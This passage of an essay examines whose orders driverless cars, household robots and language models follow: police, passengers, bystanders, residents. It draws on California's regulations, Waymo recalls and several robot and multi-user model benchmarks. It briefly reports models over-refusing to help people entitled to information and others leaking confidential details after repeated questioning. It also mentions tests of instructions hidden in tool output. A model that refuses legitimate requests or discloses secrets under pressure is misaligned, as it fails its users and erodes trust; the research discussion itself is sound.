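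The company's remote staff can do more. Since California first allowed driverless testing in 2018, it has required a link that lets them and the passengers talk to each other. Its newer rules also distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains those rules, takes both definitions from an engineering standard. Under that standard, a remote driver steers or brakes in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car information or advice and leaves the driving to its software.

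Police and firefighters gained formal powers from a 2024 state law, AB 1777, after public safety officials in San Francisco complained about driverless cars. As the California State Assembly summarises it, companies must keep a dedicated emergency phone line and give a remote human operator the ability to immobilise a car. They must also let an emergency official move the car or have it moved. Put together, the powers look like this:

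| Who | Can they stop the car? | Can they move it or send it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Can ask it to pull over | Chooses the destination |
| Other occupants | Can ask it to pull over | No |
| Company's remote staff | Yes | Yes, by advising the software or by driving remotely |
| Police and firefighters | Yes, by signalling or through the company | Yes, and they can clear a whole area |
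| Road workers | By closing a lane or road | Only by marking a detour |
| Bystanders | No formal power, but the car should stop for anyone in its way | No |
| State regulator | Can restrict or ban a whole fleet | No |

The ranking depends on the decision. An officer can make the car turn left at a junction even if C objects, but C, not the officer, decides where the car is going.

### California's rules of April 2026

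On 28 April 2026 the state adopted regulations that set time limits and procedures for some of these powers. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds over a two-way link and give them access to the car's manual override, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A firefighter can then move a car that is blocking a hydrant without waiting for a tow truck, but only if the car has a steering wheel and pedals. Some robotaxis, such as Zoox's, have neither, so somebody has to move them remotely.

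Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. Cars already inside must leave, and no others may enter. The company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave, but the cars may take longer to get out. At 50 km/h, a car can cover about 1.7 km in that time, so the message is useful for keeping traffic away from a long-burning fire but too slow to rely on for stopping a car that is about to drive over a hose.

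The message has a big advantage over a hand signal because it comes through a known channel, names an area, and applies for a period that the official sets and can extend. After commenters objected during the consultation that the draft went beyond the 2024 law, the DMV rewrote the definition so that the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for that period.

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has no driver to ticket, so the officer now fills in a notice to the manufacturer and leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as a clear danger to others. Before these rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Now it can also limit a fleet's size, operating area or speed, or the weather it drives in.

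The California DMV put some provisions of the rules into effect immediately and scheduled others for the following months. The Assembly's briefing gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for officers' notices, which seems inconsistent with the state adopting the regulations almost four months later.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", a person aboard who is in a position to drive, from journeys without one. A user-in-charge is largely immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid demand to do so and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without a user-in-charge.

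If B were the user-in-charge of C's car, the Act would specify when B should take the wheel, but not whether the car should travel at 90, 100 or 130 km/h until then. California's rules have the same gap. They identify an "end user", the person who owns or leases a driverless car that someone else made, mainly to separate that person's responsibilities from the manufacturer's. Both systems deal much more with who is responsible for the driving than with which passenger's preferences the car should follow.

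### The car that tried to pass the police

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. One of the incidents before the ban involved a traffic break, which Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car joins the freeway, turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, usually to give crews further ahead a gap in traffic to clear debris or a crash. Hogan was confused the first time but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

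A Waymo trying to get past drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three other Waymos had driven into an active construction zone the day before. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States.

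Waymo had already tried to fix this once. That summer, it filed a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, where the cars drove past signs saying the ramps were closed. The other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, noticed the problem but had no authority to correct it. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Slade as saying that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

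Waymo attributed the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better cameras wouldn't fix the second problem, which lies in how the software ranks hazards. A car can detect every cone and still choose the closed lane because something in the open lane looks worse.

Waymo addressed both faults with new software that recognized construction zones better, ranked them higher against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The software also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there, and Waymo enabled its remote assistants to do more when a car entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

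The problem continued after the June software fix. Rivers reports from the November recall documents that Waymos were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The company reported no collisions or injuries from them. We can't tell from these counts whether the fix helped, because that depends on how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

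Waymo filed two recalls in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. When it filed, it was still working on a lasting remedy for the closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. It had finished updating the software for hand-directed intersections on 6 November, about two weeks before announcing the recall.

News reports gave two totals for the vehicles involved. The correct total for November appears to be 4,488, which Rivers says covers the whole fleet, with both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The summer filing listed 3,871 vehicles and covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 for the November recalls, most likely by carrying over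 the older number.

### Recognising an order

Most people easily understand a traffic break, even if nobody has taught them the rule. But a car's software has to work out several things that a human driver barely notices deciding.

A driverless car first has to work out whether the person giving it an order has the authority to do so. Uniforms, badges and flashing lights are good evidence, but people can buy all of them. Many people who can legitimately direct traffic, such as road workers with stop signs, aren't police. A traffic cone can be a valid order even if the person who placed it left hours ago, but a prankster can put out the same kind of cone.

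The car must also determine whether an order is meant for it. An officer at a junction may signal one lane to stop while waving another through. In a traffic break, the order given from one patrol car applies to every vehicle behind it. The Phoenix closures applied to any vehicle using the ramp, so a car that read the signs correctly but treated them as meant for other traffic would have made the same mistake as a car that never detected them.

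An order may also conflict with another. A driver should normally obey an officer who waves traffic through a red light. Hogan raises a harder case, in which police divert a robotaxi onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use. The officer knows what is blocking the road, while the regulator who imposed the ban knows how badly such cars have behaved on highways. California has settled a similar conflict for heavy driverless trucks. They must generally stay off roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, except on direct routes between depots and similar places, but they may use those roads if first responders direct them there.

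Finally, the car has to judge how long an order lasts, and this seems to be where Waymo's handling of hand signals went wrong. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the collision that preceded the recall. The car followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The page summary of Rivers's article describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. An order to stop should still apply when the car briefly loses sight of the officer.

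Waymo's cars made a similar mistake around school buses. In the United States, traffic must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The cars sometimes stopped or began to stop, then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to the same filing, Waymo had designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car can get out of a bus's way by moving off, which the stop arm forbids, so the two rules may well have conflicted.

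In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymos after many had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed a fix, Claims Journal reports. A school bus's stop arm is one of the clearest orders on the road, with a fixed design, a legal meaning and an obvious end. A car that can't reliably obey it will have much more trouble with an officer's wave.

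### Ignoring an officer or obeying an impostor

No car will recognise every order correctly, so its designer has to choose which mistakes it should prefer. Suppose that a person signals to the car and q is the chance that the order is genuine. Ignoring a genuine order costs I, and obeying a fake one costs O. Obeying is better on average when q × I is greater than (1 − q) × O, which means when

q > O / (O + I)

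The costs below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what the person is asking for.

| Order | Cost of ignoring a genuine order (I) | Cost of obeying an impostor (O) | Obey if the chance that it is genuine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a quiet street | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Stop dead in a freeway lane | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Drive through a red light | 5 | 50 | 91% |

On a quiet street, the car should stop for almost anyone, because obeying a fake order wastes a minute, while ignoring a real one might endanger a child or a firefighter. The car should require strong evidence before it drives through a red light on a stranger's instructions, because doing so could kill somebody, while wrongly staying put mostly causes a queue.

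The car can also lower the stakes by responding partially. At a traffic break, it can slow down and stay behind the flashing lights instead of passing them or stopping dead. Hogan did roughly this without knowing what a traffic break was. If slowing down this way does 2 units of harm when the lights are fake, the threshold falls from 50% to about 4%. Similarly, a car waved through a red light can creep forward and look for cross traffic. If that cuts the harm from obeying an impostor from 50 to 5, the threshold drops from 91% to 50%.

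Asking a human is useful only when the car has time to wait for an answer. California requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Even if a remote assistant answered the car that quickly, a car at 105 km/h would travel about 875 metres while it waited, so it has to slow down before asking. Waiting for advice is much safer for a car already stopped at a junction, though it may annoy the officer and the drivers behind.

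If patrol cars broadcast a digitally signed message such as "stay behind me until I turn this off", a driverless car wouldn't have to guess who was giving the order, what it was, or how long it lasted. But an impostor with a stolen transmitter would be very convincing, and an officer directing traffic on foot may not have a transmitter at all, so the car would still have to obey hand signals.

The chance that an order is genuine also depends on how cars respond. If everyone learns that a reflective vest is enough to send a robotaxi down a side street, more people will try it, and a vest will become weaker evidence that an order is genuine. Impostors have less reason to stop a car than to redirect it, because they gain little from a stationary car unless they want to block the road or get at the people inside.

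Driverless cars have erred both by obeying too little and by obeying too much. The two sets of Waymo recall documents together list 24 incidents in which a car failed to heed a real lane closure. In 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Workers at a closed lane face far more danger than the passengers of a car with a cone on it, so on this evidence Waymo's bigger problem has been too little obedience. That could change if criminals began to exploit the cars' obedience.

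### Why anyone might be allowed to stop a car

The thresholds suggest that anyone may stop the machine, but only a few people may start it or send it somewhere else. Factories have long worked this way. Anybody on the floor can hit the emergency stop button, but restarting the line takes someone who knows why it stopped.

Letting someone stop a machine requires very little trust in them. That person may be wrong about what is happening and may not know what the machine should do instead, but people usually have time to find out once the machine has stopped. Someone who redirects a machine has to be right about the new path as well. A bystander such as D, on the hard shoulder, may be the only person who can see the danger. If D had to prove some authority first, the warning would come too late.

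A crash in October 2023 shows why restarting needs more care. A human hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors backed. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet (about six metres). Anybody on the pavement could have said that the car should stay where it was. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

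Stopping a car isn't always safe. A factory robot usually stands in a fenced area, while a car on a freeway has other vehicles close behind it. The California State Assembly cites research in which 58% of the driverless-car crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That doesn't prove the cars braked without good reason, and the following driver is often at fault in a rear-end crash. But NHTSA did investigate Cruise over complaints of inappropriate hard braking, and Cruise changed its software. If a passenger panics at 130 km/h and presses a button that makes the car stop abruptly, they endanger everyone aboard and anyone behind.

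A stopped car can also hurt people who are nowhere near it. In August 2023, Cruise's cars stopped at intersections and blocked emergency responders. Earlier that year, San Francisco's transportation authority had complained about unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, many on downtown streets and bus routes. If a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a patient could die, and the person who stopped the car may never hear about it. California now requires companies to report how long each immobilised car stood in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or was on rail tracks.

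The cone protesters exposed another weakness. If anyone can stop a car easily and without penalty, but only the company can restart it, one person with a stack of cones can disable cars faster than staff can free them. The protesters' aim was political, and a cone on an empty robotaxi is mostly a nuisance. The same trick is frightening when A is inside at two in the morning and a stranger outside won't move.

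A shouldn't have the power to order the car to drive into a person. Nor should the car treat everyone in front of it as a threat, since most of them will be crossing the road. It could let A call for help, keep the doors locked unless A wants them open, and back away or turn round if the street behind is clear. Backing away and turning round are movements, so under the simple division A would have no right to order them, which seems wrong. An occupant should be able to ask to leave a place, as long as the car chooses a path that doesn't endanger anyone.

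Passengers can also use the stop button against one another. Suppose A threatens to end the ride unless C agrees to go slower. If every passenger has the right to stop the car, each can veto everything else, and the most stubborn one wins, much as with the cockpit priority buttons. The button should give A only what A needs, which is a way out at the next safe place. B and C can then carry on without booking another car.

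### When someone is only asleep

Some people intervene because they are worried about a passenger rather than about the driving. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) gives the example of Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on the way home from a late birthday party in Los Angeles and next remembers firefighters opening the door to ask if everything was all right.

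A taxi driver would have turned round and said "we're here", but a robotaxi has nobody to do that, and a sleeping passenger can look just like an unconscious one through the window or on a cabin camera. A's silence was already hard to interpret when the question was whether A minded the speed, and here it might mean that A is dying.

Calling for help can be sensible even if most calls are false alarms. Suppose that one unresponsive passenger in 100 is seriously ill, that a needless visit from firefighters does 1 unit of harm, and that failing to help someone who is ill does 1,000. Calling every time then does 99 units of harm per 100 passengers, compared with 1,000 for never calling. But needless visits add up as fleets grow, and the crew that opened Kasendar's door wasn't available to anyone else at that moment.

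Quick checks on the passenger would help more than a stricter rule about who may call. The car could turn up the lights, stop the music and speak to the passenger, and then a remote assistant could try to wake them. If those steps woke nine in ten of the healthy sleepers, about ten of the 99 needless visits would remain, and the person who was ill would wait perhaps a minute longer. It makes sense to handle many strangers' warnings in the same order. The car first slows or stops if it can do so safely, and then somebody with a better view decides what happens next.

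Someone has to be able to release a stopped car. If a bystander stops a car and leaves, a remote assistant can look through the cameras and send it on. If an officer stops it, the officer should normally release it, and losing sight of the officer shouldn't count as a release. But officers get called away and forget about the car. After a few minutes without a signal, the car should contact its company, and the company should ask the police, rather than programming the car to treat the order as lapsed.

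## Conflicting requests to household and care robots

The law puts a police officer's order to stop a driverless car above the passengers' wishes. No comparable law ranks the people in a home. Family, property and guardianship law set some limits, such as what parents may decide for a young child, but they don't determine whether a robot should vacuum when one resident wants a clean floor and another wants to sleep.

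Authority at home also varies with the task and the room. Suppose A, B and C share a flat, and C buys a robot for it. C can reasonably decide when to send the robot for repair, but A should decide whether it comes into A's bedroom. If B is cooking, B's instructions should probably take priority in the kitchen until dinner is ready. A single ranking of the residents can't capture these differences.

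Some of the people with the strongest claims may own nothing in the home. A guest may not want a robot to film them. Someone who needs help washing has a claim over how the robot touches them, even if a relative bought the robot. A young child needs protection, sometimes from their own requests. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes a test in which a child called Lily mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for some. To pass, the robot has to move the wine away, because Lily can still reach the cup if the robot only refuses.

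The list of people to consider can still be short. *RobotValues* (2026), which tests household robots on conflicts between human values, counts everyone a decision materially affects as a stakeholder, but not people who merely live in the home. By that standard, C has no say in which mug the robot brings A, even though C owns the robot.

### A robot that puts the mother first

The simplest way to settle conflicts is to put one resident in charge. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a student team that did this in a competition that year. The organisers created a virtual home for a single mother who works as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home contained alcohol, confidential work documents and the mother's handgun. Seven teams tried to design a robot to fetch things for this household, but only one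 submitted a complete solution.

The team's robot, Jeeves, had to prevent harm, respect privacy and act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. It would respond to some typical requests like this:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| The boyfriend asks for an alcoholic drink | Refuses, unless the mother asks for the delivery herself |
| The daughter asks it to give the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room | Refuses, because chocolate could harm the dog |
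| The mother asks for her work documents while the others are at home | Gives them to nobody except the mother |

These rules are quick to apply, and the family can predict most of the results. But they sometimes make the robot refuse when a small change would solve the problem. In the second case, the robot could ask the daughter to put the dog in another room.

Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) describes harder cases that the judges raised. They asked what Jeeves, the robot, should do if the mother had a long-term girlfriend and the two had bought it together, or if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision. One judge imagined an armed thief breaking in and the daughter needing the gun to defend herself.

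The organisers also polled 172 people, mostly in the United States. Around 43% thought the design dealt effectively with the ethical challenges, but about 60% disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. A smaller share wanted the robot to take account of the daughter's or boyfriend's perspective. The poll covered only one design, so it doesn't show which alternative people would have preferred.

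The example of the drunk mother is a good argument for limits that apply to everyone, including the person in charge. The example of the thief is a weaker argument for flexibility, because if the robot would hand over the gun during a break-in, the boyfriend could get it by claiming that somebody was breaking in. A robot that can be talked into delivering a gun is probably more dangerous than one with a strict rule, even though the strict rule might do terrible harm in a rare emergency.

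### What families want from a shared robot

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet. . . but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, asked 15 US households to help design a shared robot that respects privacy. The 36 participants ranged in age from 3 to 67, and eight of the households included children. Each household spent up to two hours in a laboratory that resembled a living room, where they met a mobile robot called Temi. A researcher in the room controlled Temi and acted out some of the participants' suggestions.

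Most participants wanted each user to have a personal profile that other residents couldn't open without permission. The robot might recognise people by voice, face or fingerprint. About half the households wanted to restrict what guests could do with it. Li and colleagues recommend a guest mode that keeps visitors away from residents' data and requires a resident's permission before a visitor can give the robot a task. The guest mode should presumably still let a visitor stop the robot, for the same reasons a bystander should be able to stop a car.

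One mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother then wondered who should be able to turn it on and off, since she could imagine the two of them "going back and forth".

Separate profiles can't settle that argument, because the robot is either in the daughter's room or outside it. They also conflict with parents' wish for parental controls, which six of the eight households with children discussed. For younger children, parents preferred strict limits, such as disabling the robot's screen or preventing conversation. For older ones, they wanted the robot to ask permission before sensitive tasks, and they wanted to be able to review the child's interactions with it. A teenager whose parents can read those conversations doesn't have a private profile. A designer could give parents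 a veto over dangerous tasks without letting them read everything, and could relax the veto as the child grows up.

Households also disagreed about which rooms the robot could enter and where it should wait. One family's living room seemed a natural place for the charging station, but a son pointed out that his father was always there and wouldn't like it.

The study provides better evidence of disagreements than of how families would settle them. Each household met the robot only once, and most participants were White and well educated. The children gave their views in front of a parent, which may have made some less frank. People's views about privacy may not apply to arguments about whose laundry the robot should do first.

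### Whoever installs it

Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people living together disagreed about how to control shared smart-home devices. The person who installs such devices tends to have the most power over them. That person usually picks the devices, creates the main account and decides who else gets access. Similarly, the person who sets up a shared robot may be able to see where it has been and change another user's permissions, while that user may not know those settings exist.

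The person who controls a household device can invade other people's privacy without intending to. Li and colleagues mention research in which people bought a smart speaker for themselves and only later realised that it exposed everyone else at home to the same privacy risks. But some people would do it deliberately. One participant worried that someone could leave the robot recording and later watch what their roommate had done all day. The danger is much greater when one partner is trying to control the other.

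A ranking of residents could therefore make things worse if the installer writes it. The installer should not be able to override certain rights, such as each adult's right to keep the robot out of their own bedroom and to know when it is recording. Almost all the households wanted physical controls, such as an off button or a camera cover. These protect A better than a setting in C's app would, because anyone standing next to the robot can use them.

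### Rankings for language models

Many experimental home robots use language models to interpret requests, and the companies that develop these models have published their own rankings of whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, and then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic, "operators" (businesses that build products with Claude) and users in roughly decreasing order of trust.

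OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives one reason for this arrangement. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. Similarly, few people would want a household robot that overruled everyone in the family for what it calculated to be the family's good.

For a home robot, the manufacturer would be the developer or operator, and the residents would all be users. The ranking would let the manufacturer forbid the robot to hand knives to children, but it would rank a parent and a child equally. *IHDec* (2026), which proposes a way to make models follow such rankings, notes that the standard version doesn't explicitly settle conflicts between messages from the same role.

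If the robot followed the latest request, it would break the tie but reward whoever spoke last, as with the car's shared speed control. Smart speakers already have this problem and keep switching songs when two people keep asking for different ones.

Anthropic's constitution goes a little further by letting the operator give users authority over different matters, so that one might be in charge of a project's design and another of its budget. This suits a company, where job descriptions set out who is responsible for what. A robot manufacturer doesn't know who is in charge of what in C's flat, so it would probably ask the person who set up the account.

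### Testing models with several users

Most tests of instruction rankings don't cover disagreements between users. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), for example, tests whether a model puts the system's instructions above the user's, and the user's above instructions hidden in text that a software tool returns. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on conflicts between users. The interfaces they used had no separate roles for different users, so they put everyone's messages into one user role and labelled each with its sender.

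In one test, simulated colleagues with different levels of authority gave the model instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to new model development while an engineer asked to continue it. The model had to choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. Most models did this less accurately when the instructions conflicted:

| Model | Accuracy with compatible instructions | Accuracy with conflicting instructions |
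|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

Another test measured how well models protected confidential information while helping people who were entitled to see it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but 60.4 for usefulness, because it often failed to help people who had permission. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for usefulness, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. A home robot with the same weakness might keep a surprise party secret at first, then reveal it after enough questions.

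The first test measured how well models follow a ranking, not whether the ranking is fair. Yang and colleagues say their fixed hierarchy is not a recommendation. They want authority to come from explicit rules that people can inspect, and users to be able to contest a decision. They also warn that a model without a clear rule may favour assertive wording, though they didn't measure how often this happens.

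### Weighing reasons

A robot could consider people's reasons instead of their rank. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this and applies it to a robot that assesses frailty in older people. The robot guides a patient through short physical tests, such as standing with their feet together. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the patient wants to stop, or the other way round.

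Each reason becomes an argument with a base score between 0 and 1, which represents its initial importance. The two options, repeating and not repeating, are arguments too, and both start at 0.5. Arguments can support or attack one another. To find an argument's final strength, the robot first calculates

E = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers

If b is the argument's base score, its final strength S is then

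S = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is positive

S = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) when E is zero or negative

Support therefore moves an argument's strength towards 1, and attacks move it towards 0. The robot picks the option with the greater final strength.

Suppose the caregiver wants to repeat the test because the robot sometimes measures inaccurately and because people deserve a second chance, while the patient doesn't want to because they are short of time. All three reasons have a base score of 0.5. Each of the caregiver's reasons supports repeating and attacks not repeating, and the patient's reason does the opposite. The net support for repeating, E, is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so E² / (1 + E²) is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Repeating ends up with a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and not repeating with 0.4, so the robot repeats the test.

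The patient then loses their balance. This observation becomes an argument with a strength of 0.5. It supports the argument that the patient might fall, raising that argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The fall-risk argument attacks repeating, so E for repeating drops to 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has 0.505, so the robot won't repeat any more tests.

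People can also change how much a reason matters. In a second example, the caregiver wants to skip repeats because the waiting room is full, and scores this reason at 0.9. The patient wants an accurate result and scores that at 0.7, so the robot skips the repeats. When several other patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the first score to 0.6, and the robot does the repeats. The robot doesn't need retraining, and anyone can trace which reason made the difference, both of which are advantages over pooled learning.

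### How extra reasons can outweigh a fall

Under the same arithmetic, people who give more reasons have more influence. If the caregiver and the patient each give one reason scored 0.5, the options tie. If the caregiver gives three and the patient gives one, the caregiver's option wins 0.75 to 0.25. An articulate person can divide one concern into three arguments, while someone who is tired, confused or shy may say only "I don't want to".

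The caregiver can even outweigh the fall risk by adding another argument for repeating, that the patient may be in poor condition. If the caregiver adds it in the first example, after the patient has lost their balance, E rises to 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and repeating wins by about 0.57 to 0.43. Giving the fall risk the highest possible base score, 1, would only produce a tie. It would be safer to rule out dangerous options first and then weigh people's reasons only among the remaining options.

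Civit and colleagues recognise that users might manipulate the method, and suggest adding a safety layer to detect this. They also discuss giving more weight to a caregiver's arguments about health because caregivers have more expertise, but point out that this could systematically favour caregivers at the expense of patients' autonomy.

Their case study tested how the method behaves, but not whether people find it fair. They collected the possible arguments from design sessions with healthcare professionals and patients, and from watching assessments. They then calculated what the robot would choose for every combination of active arguments, with all base scores at 0.5:

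| Conflict | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient wants to repeat, caregiver doesn't | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Caregiver wants to repeat, patient doesn't | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| The second conflict, without the fall-risk arguments | 8,192 | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The percentages, which make the robot look very cautious in the first two rows, count combinations of arguments, not patients. The fall-risk argument is active in about 94% of those combinations because any one of several observations can trigger it, but real patients might trigger it much more or less often. Nobody in the study had to accept a decision that the method made against them, and the robot couldn't yet extract arguments from ordinary speech.

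In the system described in Civit (2026), *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, a person can now rank their reasons, and the system turns the ranking into base scores. Civit plans next to let people challenge the robot's decisions in ordinary language and to test the whole system with users. The ranking will help the robot learn what matters most to each person, but it can't show whether the patient's main reason is more important than the caregiver's, which is the old problem of comparing one person's loss with another's.

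### A robot that mediates

A robot could also help people reach an agreement, but it first has to notice that there is a conflict. *COMMET* gives the example of a robot told to put an apple in the sink while somebody is washing their hands there. Neither person objects to what the other wants, so the robot only has to wait a moment, and asking them to discuss it would be irritating.

In *Service robots in a multi-party setting*, Söderlund and Natorina (2024) varied whether a kitchen service robot was good or bad at detecting when its users wanted it to do conflicting things. Participants found the robot with better detection more useful and rated it more highly overall. That is a good reason to build robots that notice conflicts, but it doesn't show how a robot should resolve them or how the person who doesn't get their way would feel.

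Civit, Stower and colleagues, in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, list nine things a robot could do once it has found a conflict. It could wait for people to agree, choose at random, follow an expert or look for a compromise. It could also weigh the preferences and pick the strongest, alternate between them in proportion to their weights, or run an optimisation program. Or it could talk to one person to refine what they want, or to everyone to try to reach an agreement.

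The robot must also decide how much to explain. It could act without comment, give a reason without mentioning anybody else, say that another person wants something different, or pass on that person's reasons. Fuller explanations make compromise easier but can expose private information. If A wants the bathroom free because A feels ill, C may only need to know that somebody else needs the room.

The main example is a home robot that brings someone food and drink. The person's nutritionist has told the robot that the person should have less sugar, but the person asks for a soda. If the robot refuses, the person may stop trusting it and fetch the soda anyway. The robot could instead offer water or explain what the nutritionist recommends. It could also tell the nutritionist that the person accepted the water but seemed unhappy, which might lead to an agreement on a few sodas a week.

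Suppose a person asks a care robot for a soda and their nutritionist objects. If the person is an adult who can make their own decisions, the nutritionist is giving advice, and the robot should bring the soda if the person still wants it after a reminder. It also shouldn't report the person's mood to the nutritionist without permission. The answer might be different for a young child, or for someone whose condition makes a sugary drink immediately dangerous.

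The proposal has not yet led to an experiment on which of these actions people accept, but *LUDIUS* gives some idea of how well current models might carry them out. Kim and colleagues had models control a simulated robot through 750 scored episodes of household life. A hundred of these focused on situations involving several people, and every model had its lowest success rate on those. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of them and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71%, compared with 83.5% and 82.0% over the whole benchmark.

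Negotiation was among the three weakest of 15 social skills in the other household episodes. Under the benchmark's definition, a robot negotiates well if it offers terms that each person can decline and revises them after a refusal. The three weakest skills had average pass rates between 63% and 68% across the best model from each of six developers. Another of the three was keeping track of what each person knows and believes, which a mediator also needs to do.

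Real homes are probably harder for a robot than the simulator, which told it who was speaking. One mother in Li and colleagues' study wondered how a robot would cope with her three-year-old, who talks all the time. Kim and colleagues also designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome. When two people want different things, several outcomes may be reasonable, and the hard part is getting both people to accept one.

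### When to follow a ranking and when to ask

A fixed ranking is fast, and everyone can know the result in advance. If a parent says "stop" and a child says "keep going" while a robot is carrying a pot of boiling water, there is no time for a discussion. Predictability also protects people who dislike arguing, because they don't have to defend their position every time.

If a robot settles conflicts by ranking its users, the same people lose every time. A child at the bottom of the ranking would never choose the music, and the robot would put a parent's passing whim ahead of something that mattered a great deal to the child. Mediation can take account of how much each person cares, but it interrupts people. One of Li and colleagues' participants complained that repeatedly telling a robot what not to record would feel disruptive. A robot that started a discussion about every minor conflict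 would be at least as disruptive.

Whether the robot should ask everybody depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the household's ranking favours the wrong request in one conflict out of five, and the annoyance of asking everybody counts as 2 units of harm. If playing the wrong music does 5 units of harm, following the ranking does 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit on average, so the robot shouldn't ask. If throwing away the wrong papers does 50 units of harm, following the ranking does 10 units on average, so asking is much better, as long as it usually leads to the right decision.

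An agreement between residents may not reflect what each of them wants if one is much better at arguing. Resident C might give a fluent explanation of why the robot should clean at seven in the morning, while resident A mumbles something and gives in. The agreement would look voluntary, and the robot might learn that A likes early cleaning. Small children, people with dementia, people who have difficulty speaking and anyone afraid of another resident would be at an even greater disadvantage.

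The robot can reduce this bias by asking each person the same short question separately, and by not giving a request more weight because it comes with more reasons. It can also record whose requests it turns down, to detect whether A always loses. These measures don't help much if C controls the robot's settings, or if A expects C to find out what A said.

A mixture of methods seems best for most homes. Safety limits should apply to everybody, and each person should control their own room and belongings as far as their age and abilities allow. Residents can agree on a simple ranking or rota for routine shared choices, and change it when it stops working. The robot then needs to mediate only when the stakes are high and there is time to talk. While it waits for an answer, it should do whatever is easiest to undo, such as leaving the papers on the table.

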